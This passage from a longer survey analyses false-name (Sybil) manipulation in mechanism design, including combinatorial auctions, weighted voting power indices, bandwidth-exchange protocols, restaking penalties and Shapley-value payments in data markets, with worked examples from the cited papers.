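Iwasaki and colleagues designed the adaptive reserve price auction to avoid this weakness by deriving the reserve prices from the other bids. It works for bidders who each want one bundle, and it treats any bid for two or more goods as a bid for all the goods on sale. Let V be the highest bid for all the goods, and let a and b be the two highest bids for different single goods, with a ≥ b.

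- If V is at least 2b and at least a, the bidder who offered V gets everything.
- If V is at least 2b but less than a, the bidder who offered a gets her good and the rest stay unsold.
- If V is less than 2b, the bidders who offered a and b get their goods and the rest stay unsold. Each pays V/2, or more if there are high losing bids for single goods.

Suppose a rival offers 12 for a pair of goods, and a bidder who wants only the pair values it at 14. Under one name, she pays 12. If she bids 7 for each good under two names, both names win because 2 × 7 is more than 12, but each pays 6, so she saves nothing. VCG would have charged her only 10 in total for the same two bids.

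This protection can make the outcome less efficient when the single-good bids come from different people. If they bid 9 and 5 against the rival's 12 for the pair, the auction gives the rival both goods because 2 × 5 is less than 12. The total value is 12, but selling the goods separately would have achieved 14.

The auction's ratio is exactly 2/(m + 1), the highest that the theorem allows. When the bidder who offered V wins, one single-good bid can be as high as V, but bids for the other single goods are at most V/2, and bids for larger bundles are at most V/2 per good. The best possible total is therefore at most V + (m − 1)V/2 = (m + 1)V/2. The ratio is at least as high in the other two cases.

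The auction never has more than two winners, however many goods there are. It is still the best possible in the worst case, which shows how weak this kind of guarantee is. For bidders who might accept several different bundles, Iwasaki and colleagues left a gap between the 1/m that Set achieves and the upper limit of 2/(m + 1).

### How much value VCG keeps when bidders cheat

*False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) argues that honest bidding is not worth this loss of efficiency. An auctioneer wants honest bids because they help her find a good allocation. If VCG finds a reasonably good one despite false names, she may not need to prevent them.

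Their guarantee depends on how strongly the goods complement each other. A bidder's values are α near-submodular if a good never adds more than α times as much value to a bundle as it adds to a smaller bundle inside it. If α is 1, owning other goods never makes a good more valuable to her, and if α is 2, it can at most double the good's value.

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta prove two theorems about Nash equilibria of the VCG auction. Each guarantees at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total value, regardless of the number of goods.

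- **Many manipulators.** Any number of bidders may use false names. All true values and all bids must be α near-submodular, and nobody may bid in a way that risks a loss.
- **One manipulator.** A single bidder may submit any false-name bids at all, including bids far above her true values. Everyone else bids honestly under one name and has α near-submodular values.

The proof for many manipulators starts from the fact that any bidder could drop her false names and bid honestly. She could then get the bundle she would have in the best allocation, at a price no higher than the declared value the others lose by giving it up. Her equilibrium utility must be at least as high as it would be if she did this. Summing over all bidders, the equilibrium value W is at least the best value minus the sum of those losses. Near-submodularity limits that sum to α times the total declared value, which is at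 most W because nobody overbids. So W is at least the best value minus αW, which rearranges to the guarantee.

The adding-up step in the printed proof is incomplete. It uses the same fallback allocation for every bidder, although the best allocation without bidder 1 may differ from the best one without bidder 2. The proof for one manipulator avoids this problem because it removes only that bidder. Its bound is also almost tight, since in some cases VCG keeps only 1/α of the best value.

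### The broadband example

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta give an example with two broadband licences and two companies, which they call Dodgers and Horizon. The values are in billions of dollars.

| Bidder | Licence 1 | Licence 2 | Both licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgers | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Horizon | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Dodgers and Horizon bid honestly, Dodgers wins both licences and pays the seller 4. The total value is 8, so Dodgers keeps the other 4.

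Horizon can instead bid 8 for licence 1 under one name and 8 for licence 2 under another. The two bids total 16, so both names win. Each name pays 1, because without its bid Dodgers would have won one licence, which on its own is worth 1 to Dodgers. Horizon pays 2 in total for licences worth 4 to it, so it gains 2. The seller's revenue falls from 4 to 2, and the total value falls from 8 to 4.

A first licence is worth only 1 to Dodgers and a second is worth 7, so α is 7 and the guarantee is 1/8 of the best value, or 1 billion dollars. The actual outcome achieves half of the best value. Only the one-manipulator theorem applies, because Horizon bids 8 under each of its names for licences that are worth 4 to it. These bids are a gamble, because Horizon would have paid more than the licences were worth to it if a third company had offered 7 for licence 1.

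The Set auction would have done better in this case, selling the pair to Dodgers for 4 and achieving the full value of 8. But if fifty bidders each want a different one of fifty goods and value it equally, Set achieves only a fiftieth of the possible value, while VCG gives every bidder the good they want.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table shows the share of the best total value that each result guarantees or permits.

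| | 2 goods | 10 goods | 50 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for immune auctions, all values: 2/(m + 1) | 66.7% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| Set auction: 1/m | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| VCG in equilibrium, α = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| VCG in equilibrium, α = 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| VCG in equilibrium, α = 7 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

VCG's 50% and the 3.9% limit for fifty goods apply to different bidders, so they aren't directly comparable. The proof of the limit relies on a bidder who values only the full set of goods. For her, α is infinite, because the last good is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing without it, so VCG's guarantee is 0. An auctioneer who has to allow for such bidders can't use the guarantee to justify VCG.

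A fairer comparison considers only bidders with limited complementarity. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta point out that the guarantee of the existing immune auctions still falls to 1/m on this class, even if every bidder values a bundle at the sum of its goods' separate values. VCG has the better guarantee whenever m is greater than 1 + α. When α is 7, Set's guarantee is better for two goods, while VCG's is slightly better for ten and far better for fifty.

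Even this comparison favours VCG somewhat. The 1/m figure applies to auctions that remain immune whatever bids they receive. If the auctioneer can refuse bids that treat goods as complements, VCG with gross-substitutes bids is both immune and fully efficient, so the auctioneer doesn't have to choose. The figure also describes only known designs, and no theorem here rules out a better immune auction for bidders with limited complementarity.

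An immune auction also doesn't require the auctioneer to predict anyone's behaviour, while the VCG guarantee holds only in a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium without randomized bidding may not exist, and bidders in a one-off auction with secret bids have no obvious way to reach an equilibrium.

VCG and other truthful auctions also have a practical drawback. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) notes that outside gross substitutes, finding the best allocation can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods. Fifty goods form more than a quadrillion bundles. For general values, the best known deterministic strategy-proof auction that avoids this problem guarantees only a share on the order of (log m)/m, even when nobody can use false names. Set's guarantee of 1/m is lower only by a logarithmic factor. Compared with auctions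 that are practical for many goods, an immune auction therefore gives up much less efficiency than the table suggests.

### When bidders don't know their rivals

Horizon's trick works because Horizon knows what Dodgers will bid. A bidder who doesn't know her rivals' bids may lose by splitting. In the earlier example with values (7, 7, 14), splitting saved the bidder 2 against a rival who wanted only the pair, but cost her 6 against a rival who would take either good. If she faces the first rival with probability q and the second otherwise, splitting gains her 2q − 6(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 3/4.

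Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2020), in *VCG under Sybil (False-Name) Attacks*, study VCG auctions in which bidders know the probability distribution of the others' values but not the values themselves. They ask when honest bidding under one name is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each bidder's best choice on average if everyone else does the same. In the full version, *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), they write that this is, as far as they know, the first such analysis of VCG with false names.

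Whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on a property of the distribution that Gafni and colleagues call the granularity threshold. They show that it is an equilibrium in a large class of cases, but only for two identical items and bidders who each want one particular quantity. An auctioneer selling ten different licences can't rely on this result. She would also need to know the distribution, which a false-name-proof auction doesn't require.

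Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, drop the probabilities and assume bidders are very cautious. To compare two strategies by their "distinguishable safety level" (DSL), a bidder looks only at the situations in which they would give her different utilities, and prefers the one whose worst result in those situations is better. If all bidders choose this way, VCG achieves the highest possible total value, for any bidder values and any number of false names.

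Such a bidder never lets her names' combined bid for a bundle exceed its value to her, because a rival's bid could then make her pay too much. She doesn't let it fall below that value either, because she might miss a profitable purchase. Her names' highest combined bid for each bundle therefore equals its value to her, and the auctioneer finds the best allocation even if some bidders split their bids. The result requires bids in discrete steps, and Gafni and Tennenholtz give a counterexample for continuous bids. More importantly, it assumes there are no bidders like Horizon, who accept some risk for a large gain.

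Gafni and Tennenholtz also show that, without this caution, a false-name attack can push VCG's share of the best value arbitrarily close to 0. This can happen when bidders have several price lists for the goods and value each bundle by whichever list gives the highest total. With such values, α has no upper limit. The attacker has to overbid and needs to know the other bids to do so safely.

Gafni and Tennenholtz mention a third option, selling each good separately in a first-price or second-price auction. Earlier work showed that if the distribution of values is common knowledge, separate sales achieve a constant fraction of the best value for these bidders, and also for the broader class who never value a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. Gafni and Tennenholtz observe that single-item auctions are immune to false names, so these guarantees still hold when bidders can use them.

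### Worst cases outside combinatorial auctions

In procurement, false names can make the buyer overpay. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies a buyer who needs a team of suppliers, such as the owners of the links that form a path through a network. A supplier who owns one link can pretend it is a chain of links with different owners, each of whom wants to be paid. The paper measures a mechanism by its frugality ratio, the largest possible ratio of its payments to a benchmark that generalizes the second-lowest cost. For any false-name-proof mechanism, this ratio grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of links in the network.

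In an immune auction, a supplier who poses as two must not earn more in total than she would under one name. At least one of the two names therefore earns at most half the original payment. After d such splits, some name can earn at most 1/2ᵈ of the original payment. If a real supplier in that position has costs slightly above this amount, the mechanism has to reject her and pay a rival the full original price.

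If each supplier owns only one link, a mechanism that doubles a team's total bid for each member after the first is false-name-proof, and its frugality ratio is at most 2ⁿ. For suppliers who own several links, Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues propose a mechanism that sets a maximum price in advance and sometimes buys nothing. In tests on 100 random 40-node networks, assuming nobody cheated, it achieved on average about 80% of the surplus that VCG achieved with the same maximum price, and never less than about 60%. The typical loss can therefore be moderate even when the worst case is exponential.

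The same halving appears in cake cutting, the problem of dividing a good such as land or computer time among people who want different parts of it. *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting* (Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues, 2015) studies mechanisms that are false-name-proof and never leave anyone preferring another person's share to their own. With n participants, such a mechanism can't guarantee that it will hand out more than n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the cake that people want. That limit is all of it for two people, three quarters for three, and about 2% for ten.

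Tsuruta and colleagues match this limit with a mechanism that gives each of t people who want the same piece 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ of it and discards the rest. Each additional name halves everyone's share, so a person with two names gets the same total as she would with one. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call this approach "pie shrinking with crowding" and also apply it to sharing rewards. If the data pool described at the beginning divided its 8,000 dollars among eight accounts this way, each would receive 62.50 dollars and the pool would keep 7,500. A contributor who opened two more accounts would earn only about 47 dollars from all three.

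The loss disappears if people can create any number of names but collect a share under only one, for instance because they have to pick it up in person. Splitting each contested piece equally is then false-name-proof, envy-free and efficient. Tsuruta and colleagues leave open whether a false-name-proof mechanism could waste less if it did not have to prevent envy.

Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, studies a good that costs a fixed amount however many people use it and that the provider can withhold from some people, such as a subscription website. The social cost of an outcome is the cost of providing the good plus the value it would have had for everyone left out. If a mechanism is deterministic, anonymous, truthful, individually rational and immune to false names, and meets a technical continuity condition, the worst-case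 ratio of its social cost to the lowest possible social cost grows at least in proportion to the number of people, n. If payments must also cover the cost of providing the good, this ratio is at least (n + 1)/2.

A simple rule achieves this. If at least two people bid half the cost or more, each of those bidders gets access and pays half the cost. Otherwise, one person can have the good by paying the full cost. An extra name can lower the price from the full cost to half, but the person then pays that half twice, once under each name.

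Without the immunity requirement, the Shapley value mechanism does much better. It finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost, and charges them that share. Its worst-case ratio is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For fifty people, the ratio is about 4.5, compared with 25.5 for the best immune mechanism that covers its costs.

The Shapley value mechanism isn't immune to false names, but false names don't always do harm. Suppose the good costs 1, one person values it at slightly more than 1, and two others value it at slightly less than 1/3. If all three are honest, the first person pays 1 and the others get nothing. If she bids 1/4 under each of two names, four accounts are willing to pay 1/4 each. She then pays 1/2 in total, and the other two also get access.

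Mazorra proves this more generally. If people avoid strategies when another would always do at least as well and sometimes better, false names never raise the social cost above its level under honest bidding, so the mechanism keeps its harmonic-number guarantee. The result also covers costs that rise with the number of users, as long as each additional user adds no more to the cost than the one before.

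## Calculating what a divided resource earns

A bidder can invent as many bids as she likes, but someone who splits votes, bandwidth or stake among several names has only a fixed amount to divide. Splitting can still raise or lower the total earned, because under many payment rules two halves of a resource don't earn the same as the whole.

The simplest setting is a weighted voting game. Each player has a weight, and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The notation [6; 2, 2, 2] describes a game with quota 6 and three players of weight 2. The weights can be votes, or money or computing power that people contribute to a task with a minimum requirement. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) studies what happens if players are paid according to their power and one of them splits her weight. A political party could do this by splitting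 in two before an election.

The usual measure of power is the Shapley-Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to a voting game. A player's index is the fraction of all orders of arrival in which she is pivotal, meaning that her arrival turns a losing group into a winning one.

### Three ways to split two votes

If three players have weight 2 each, then by symmetry each has a third of the power, whatever the quota. Suppose the third player splits her weight between two names of weight 1. The four names can now arrive in 24 orders, and her combined power depends on the quota.

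- **Quota 6.** Every name is needed, so the last to arrive is always pivotal. One of her names comes last in 12 of the 24 orders, so her power rises from 1/3 to 1/2.
- **Quota 5.** The other two players have 4 between them and need only one of her names. A name of hers is pivotal only if it arrives third, after both of them. This happens in 4 orders, so her power falls to 1/6.
- **Quota 4.** A name of hers is pivotal if it arrives third, after her other name and one of the other players, when the total stands at 3. This happens in 8 orders, so her power is still 1/3.

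At quota 6, each half of her weight is as essential as another player's full weight, so each half earns as much as another player. At quota 5, her two names are substitutes, so once one has arrived, the other adds nothing. The other two players gain the pivotal positions she loses and are now pivotal in 10 orders each.

The Banzhaf index measures a player's power by counting the coalitions in which that player is pivotal and dividing by the sum of these counts over all players. In all three games, the change has the same direction under this index as under the Shapley-Shubik index, but a different size.

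| Quota | Shapley-Shubik power after the split | Split gain | Banzhaf power after the split | Split gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12/24 = 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 5 | 4/24 = 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 8/24 = 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The same split can raise a player's power under one index and lower it under the other. In the game [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the first player has a Shapley-Shubik power of 2/5 and a Banzhaf power of 5/17. If she splits her weight equally between two names, all six names have equal power, and her two together hold a third of the total under either index. That is less than her original Shapley-Shubik power but more than her original Banzhaf power.

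When a player splits into two names, her Banzhaf payment changes only because the final step divides by the total for all players. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) shows that the number of coalitions in which each name is pivotal adds up to exactly twice the player's original number. The number of possible coalitions also doubles, so her Banzhaf value before the final division stays the same. The split does change how often the other players are pivotal, which affects the total and therefore her payment. A designer who pays the undivided value removes the gain from two-way splits in voting games, but the payments no longer add up to a fixed budget.

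### How much two names can gain or lose

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a game with n players, splitting into two names multiplies a player's Shapley-Shubik power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. If one of her names can be pivotal at some position in an order of the other players, she would also have been pivotal there with her full weight. Each such position gives at most 2n new orders in which one of her names is pivotal, because either name can be the pivotal one and the other can go in any of n places. The total number of orders grows by a factor of n + 1, so the ratio is at most 2n/(n + 1). A game in which every player is needed to win reaches this limit, as at quota 6 above, where n = 3 and the ratio is 6/4.

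The possible loss is much larger. Each old order in which she was pivotal produces at least two new ones, since her names can take her place in either sequence, but it may produce only two. Her power can therefore shrink by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2, as it did at quota 5. The printed theorem inverts this fraction, but the proof and the summary of results give it correctly. With 100 players, the best possible split multiplies her power by 1.98, and the worst leaves her with about a fiftieth of it.

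For the Banzhaf index, the gain is also at most a factor of 2, and large games can come arbitrarily close to it. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a factor of order n, though their worst example loses only a factor of order √n. In one version of that example, a player has weight 200, the quota is 150 and 99 others have weight 1. She can win alone and the others can't win without her, so she has all the power. If she splits into two names of weight 100, neither can win alone, and their combined Banzhaf power is only about 0.20.

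These limits apply only to splits into two names. In the game [6; 5, 5], each player has a Shapley-Shubik power of 1/2. If one player splits her weight into two whole numbers, her power rises to 2/3, but if she splits it into five names of weight 1, it falls to 1/6. But Aziz and Paterson show that using several names always increases a player's power when every player is essential.

### Finding a split that pays

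A player gains only by picking the right split, and Aziz and colleagues show that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time. Their proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

Three players have weights 8, 16 and 24, which are eight times the numbers in the list 1, 2, 3. A fourth player has weight 2, and the quota is 26, which is half of the others' total plus 2. She is pivotal only for a group that weighs exactly 24. Such a group exists because 1 + 2 = 3, so she can raise her Banzhaf power by splitting into 1 + 1. If the list couldn't be divided into two parts with equal sums, she would never be pivotal, however many names she used. Anyone who could always tell whether splitting raises her power could therefore also solve the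 partition problem.

The computational difficulty offers little protection in practice because it depends on very large weights. If the weights are modest whole numbers, a manipulator can try every split into two names and estimate her power under each by sampling random orders of the players.

Aziz and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games with 5 to 24 players, drawing weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and the quota uniformly between zero and the total weight. In every setting, they tried all whole-number splits and found at least one profitable split in over 95.5% of games for the Shapley-Shubik index and over 92.5% for the Banzhaf index. They counted a split as profitable only if the gain was more than twice the accuracy of their estimates, so if anything these figures are slightly too low.

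Most individual splits did harm, however. In every setting, fewer than 40% were profitable under the Shapley-Shubik index and fewer than 45% under the Banzhaf index. The profitable share ranged from under 1% to over 99% across games. A player who knows the weights and the quota will usually find a way to gain, but splitting without that knowledge will usually result in a loss. The experiment used an unusually wide range of quotas, so the percentages may not apply to bodies that always decide by simple majority.

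### When several players split at once

The results so far assume that only one player splits. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) allows any number of players to split into any number of names. All weights are whole numbers. Small players have weight 1 and can't split, while big players have weight 2 or more and can.

The combined Shapley-Shubik power of the big players is never more than twice their share of the total weight, however they split. The proof first establishes this limit for every game in which nobody splits. A split produces another game of the same kind, in which the big players' identities have the same total weight as before, so the limit still applies.

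The comparison is with their share of the weight, not their power before the split, which can be much smaller. If a player of weight 10 and ten players of weight 1 must all agree, the big player has only 1/11 of the power. Splitting into ten names would raise this to 1/2, her exact share of the weight. Power can also exceed a player's share of the weight. If a player of weight 10 faces nine players of weight 1 and the quota is 10, she has all the power with 53% of the weight, close to the limit of twice her share.

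A lone big player can always get a share of the power equal to her share of the weight by splitting into names of weight 1, because all names are then equal. This split therefore earns at least half as much as the best possible one. When there are several big players, the limit protects the small players as a group, but it doesn't stop one big player from gaining a great deal at another's expense. Under a separate limit on individuals, a player of weight a who uses c names in a game that started with n players can't have more than a/(n + c − 1) of the power.

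Under the Banzhaf index, no such limit exists. Gafni and colleagues describe a player of weight 3,200 among 64,000 players of weight 1, with the quota at half the total weight. She has about 5% of the weight and almost all the Banzhaf power. The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each small player flipped a coin to decide whether to join. The number who join is almost always within a few hundred of half, so her 3,200 votes nearly always decide the result. Splitting into single votes would cut her power to about 5%.

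Gafni and colleagues also conjecture that the big players can never lose more than half of their combined Shapley-Shubik power by splitting. They checked every game in which the small players' total weight and the big players' total weight are both below 25, comparing about 1.25 billion pairs of games before and after splits. In the worst case, the big players' combined power fell by a factor of 1.96.

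### Exchanging bandwidth

In file-sharing networks, participants pay each other in kind. BitTorrent, the best-known example, encourages people to upload data by rewarding those who upload to others. Economists model this with the proportional response protocol, which Cheng, Deng and colleagues, in *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange*, describe as follows. Each participant has a fixed upload capacity and can exchange data only with her neighbours in the network. In the first round, she divides her capacity equally among them. In every later round, she gives each neighbour u a share that matches what u gave her in the round before:

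amount to u = her capacity × (amount from u last round) / (total she received last round).

A participant's utility is the total amount she receives. The exchanges settle into a market equilibrium, in which each participant gets the most she can obtain at prices that balance supply and demand.

Ben, Ana, Cleo and Dan form a chain in which each can exchange only with the people next to them. Their capacities are 12, 12, 60 and 36. In equilibrium, Ben gives all 12 to Ana because he has nobody else. Cleo gives 6 to Ana and 54 to Dan. Ana receives twice as much from Ben as from Cleo, so she has to give Ben 8 and Cleo 4. Ana's utility is 12 + 6 = 18.

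Now Ana sets up two names, one connected to Ben and the other to Cleo. She assigns almost no capacity to the first and nearly all 12 to the second. Ben still gives her 12, because he has nobody else to give it to. Cleo now receives about 12 from Ana's second name and 36 from Dan, so she gives that name a quarter of her 60, which is 15. Ana's utility rises to about 27, a gain of 50%.

When Ana uses one name, the protocol requires her to repay Ben generously. If she uses two, each name has a single neighbour and gives that neighbour all its capacity, so Ana controls how much each neighbour gets by choosing how to split her capacity between the names. If Cleo's capacity were 1,200 and Dan's 1,188, Ana would get 12.12 with one name and nearly 24, almost double, with two.

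The protocol resists simpler lies. Earlier work cited in *Limiting the Deviation Incentives in Resource Sharing Networks* (Cheng, Deng and Li, 2020) showed that nobody gains by cutting connections or misreporting her capacity, and *Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol* proves that the distributed protocol is truthful. As with majority voting, truthfulness when each participant uses one identity does not guarantee that nobody gains by using several.

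### Why the gain is at most double

Researchers measure the attack by its incentive ratio, the largest possible split gain over all networks, capacities and ways of splitting. They first found the ratio for special networks. *Agent incentives of strategic behavior in resource exchange* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) proved that an attacker can at most double her utility if the network is a tree (a network without loops). Ana's chain is a tree, and the last example shows how close an attacker can get to that limit. For a network that forms a single loop, the first bounds put the ratio between 2 and 4, or at exactly 2 if the number of participants is even. If everyone is connected to everyone else, the ratio is √2, or about 1.41.

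For general networks, Cheng, Deng and Li proved a limit of 3 in 2020. *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lowered it to 2, and it cannot go lower because trees already reach 2.

Both proofs use a method called the bottleneck decomposition to calculate the equilibrium. It starts by finding the group of participants whose neighbours have the least capacity relative to the group's own. In the chain, this group is Ben and Cleo, who have 72 between them, while their neighbours Ana and Dan have 48. The ratio, α, is 48/72 = 2/3. Members of the bottleneck group receive α for each unit they give, and their neighbours receive 1/α. Ben therefore gets 8 for his 12, and Ana gets 18 for hers. In a larger network, the method then removes both groups and repeats the calculation on the rest.

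The proof of the limit of 3 follows the attacker's utility as she moves step by step from honesty to the attack.

1. It is enough to consider attacks with one name per neighbour, since no other split does better.
2. First give each name exactly what the attacker already gave that neighbour. For Ana, this means 8 for the name facing Ben and 4 for the name facing Cleo. Nothing changes yet.
3. Raise the capacity of every name that will have more in the final attack, without taking anything from the others. Ana's name facing Cleo goes from 4 to 12, and her utility rises from 18 to 27. Cheng, Deng and Li show that this step at most doubles the utility of someone in a bottleneck group and at most triples that of a neighbour such as Ana.
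4. Lower the capacity of the remaining names to their final levels. Ana's name facing Ben drops from 8 to almost 0. This step never increases her utility.

The later proof also analyses how the bottleneck decomposition changes, and it reduces the limit to 2 in all cases.

The theorem limits the attacker's gain but not the harm to others. When Ana attacks, Ben's receipts fall from 8 to almost nothing, and Dan's fall from 54 to 45. The theorem also covers only one attacker at a time. A designer can use it to judge how tempting an attack is, but not how much damage many attackers would do to the network.

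### Paying in proportion to the resource

The proportional response protocol rewards people in proportion to what they give each neighbour, but the rate differs between participants. Ana gets 1.5 units for each unit she gives, and Ben gets 2/3 of a unit. A rule that pays everyone the same rate removes any benefit from splitting. Suppose a pool distributes R dollars among identities that hold W units of the resource in total, and an identity holding w units receives R·w/W. Someone who holds a + b units receives R(a + b)/W under one name and R·a/W + R·b/W under two. W doesn't change, so the two amounts are equal and the split gain is exactly 1.

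No other rule has this property if the rule must always pay out the full R, ignore who is behind each name, and keep the total that people receive together the same when they divide or combine their holdings.

1. Pick one identity and imagine that all the others combine their holdings under one name. Their total pay stays the same, so the pay of the identity that stayed out does too. Its pay can therefore depend only on its own holding w and the overall total W. Call it f(w).
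2. If someone with a + b units splits them, her total pay must stay the same, so f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).
3. If every unit had its own name, each would receive R/W, because the rule ignores names and pays out everything. By step 2, a holder of w units receives w times as much, which is the proportional payment.

The same argument covers fractions of a unit if payments are never negative.

The third condition also forbids gains from merging, which false-name-proofness does not require. Paying in proportion to the square of each holding also discourages splitting. With holdings of 2, 1 and 1, the largest holder gets 4/6 of the money under one name and only 2/4 if she splits her holding evenly between two. But this rule pays her more than her share of the resource, and the two small holders would earn more by merging.

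False-name-proofness rules out favouring small holders in this way. Suppose one person holds k units and everyone else holds one. If she splits into k names, each of the W names holds one unit and receives an equal share of the pool R, so she receives kR/W in total. A false-name-proof rule that doesn't depend on names and pays out the whole pool must therefore give her at least that much under one name. The designer can pay her less only by withholding part of the pool, as the halving rules for cake cutting do, or by finding out who is behind the names.

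The conflict also affects prices designed to reduce inequality. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) studies markets in which the price per unit rises with the amount a buyer takes, so that large buyers leave more for others. In one version, the total price is the square of a weighted sum of the quantities. A buyer who would pay 100 for ten units under one name would pay 25 + 25 = 50 if she split them equally between two names, and only 10 if she used ten. Linear prices would remove her reason to split, but also the redistribution. The paper finds that honest buying can still be an equilibrium when identities cost something and prices are close enough to linear.

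Proportional payment also ignores how much each holding matters. In the voting game [8; 4, 4, 1], the smallest player is never pivotal, so her Shapley-Shubik power is 0, but a proportional rule pays her 1/9 of the total. In [10; 9, 1], both players are indispensable, but the smaller one gets only a tenth. Proportional payment also works only for a resource that people can't copy, such as votes or coins in a locked account.

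### Stake pools and restaking

Many blockchains use stake, money that participants lock up as a deposit. The system picks at random who adds the next block, with chances proportional to stake, so splitting a deposit across several identities doesn't change the owner's total chance. Making splitting unprofitable is harder when the designer has other goals as well.

One such aim is to spread control among many stake pools, in which people combine their deposits under one operator. Suppose the designer pays each pool in proportion to its stake, but stops counting stake above 100 units. An operator with 200 units in one pool earns as much as one with 100, so she splits her stake evenly between two pools and doubles her income. The cap produces two pools, but one person still controls both. Removing the cap would remove her reason to split, but also the pressure on pools to stay small.

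Another aim is to punish misconduct. In a restaking network, participants called validators use the same deposit to back several services, and they lose part of it if they attack one, a penalty known as slashing. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) distinguishes two attacks in which validators use false names to reduce this penalty.

In the first, the attacker keeps some of her names out of the attack. Suppose she has 200 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the penalty is half of the attacking identity's deposit. If she deposits it all under one name, she loses 100. If 100 ether is enough to carry out the attack, she can put the other 100 under a separate name and lose only 50.

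In the second case, she attacks under several names. This can reduce her losses when the penalty rises steeply with the number of offences. Suppose an identity loses 10% of its deposit for attacking one service and 40% for attacking two. If she deposits 200 ether under one name and attacks two services, she loses 80 ether. If she deposits 100 ether under each of two names and attacks one service with each, she loses 20 ether in total.

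*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* compares two rules for partial penalties, called marginal and multiplicative slashing. Marginal slashing prevents only one of the two attacks. Multiplicative slashing prevents the other, but doesn't always prevent the first. The paper then proves that no slashing mechanism can prevent both, so a designer has to decide which attack is more dangerous.

Whether the network is Sybil-proof also depends on how validators and services are connected. According to the paper, it remains Sybil-proof if each possible connection exists independently with the same probability. This no longer holds if the network consists of two blocks with different conditions and the attacker's deposit is large enough to make success likely in one block but not in the other.

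Let p be the chance of a profitable attack under one name, and let γ be the average chance for a name with almost no deposit. If the attacker divides her deposit among k names whose attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least

1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ.

The chance that at least one of k names succeeds, 1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ, approaches 1 as k grows, so it eventually exceeds p. If p is 50% and γ is 10%, seven names are enough, because 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 52%. The result requires that a name with a negligible deposit still has some chance of success. It also assumes that the names succeed or fail independently, which is less plausible if two of them attack the same service.

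## Calculating what a split dataset earns

Paying in proportion to the amount contributed removes the gain from splitting votes or locked coins, but it works badly for training data. A dataset's size is a poor guide to how much it improves a model, and anyone can increase the size by copying data. Many proposals therefore base data providers' payments on the improvement itself.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market of this kind. In its running example, retail stores sell records of foot traffic to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The company can't tell in advance whose records will help, but it knows what a better forecast is worth, so it can bid, say, $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy. The marketplace trains a model on the records, charges the company for the gain in accuracy and divides the revenue among the stores.

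Dividing the revenue is a coalitional game, which Burnat and Davidson call a data-value game. The value v(S) of a group of providers S is the performance of a model trained on their combined data, minus its performance with no data. Suppose accuracy is 50% with no data, 70% with A's data, 72% with B's and 80% with both. A adds 20 points if her data is added first and 8 if it is added second, so her Shapley value is the average, 14. B adds 22 or 10, so his is 16. At $1,000 a point, A receives $14,000 and B receives $16,000.

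The two datasets are worth 20 and 22 points separately but only 30 together, because they overlap. Some other datasets are worth more together than apart. Data also differs from votes and bandwidth because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and many people can use it at once, as Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Data Markets*.

### Skills that agents can divide or hide

An earlier model covers division but not copying. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, study agents who each hold a set of skills, which can include resources such as datasets. They assign values to sets of skills instead of sets of agents, because an agent's total worth doesn't determine what half of her skills would be worth. An agent can spread her skills over several names, pool them with other agents under one name, or hide some of them. She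 can't claim a skill she lacks, because the others would find out when they needed it.

One remedy is to treat every skill as a separate player, calculate its Shapley value and pay each agent the total for the skills she reports. Agents then gain nothing from false names or pooling, because the payment for a skill is the same whichever name reports it. But they may gain from hiding skills.

Suppose a project needs skill a and either b or c, and produces a value of 1. One agent has a, and another has b and c. If the skills are added in random order, a completes the project unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Skills b and c get 1/6 each, so the second agent receives 1/3. If she hides c, then a and b are both essential, and she receives 1/2. Hiding c increases her share because b and c can replace each other.

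Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, remove this incentive. They first calculate the Shapley value sh(s, T) of each skill s in the set T of all skills that anyone might have. If the agents report the set S, skill s receives

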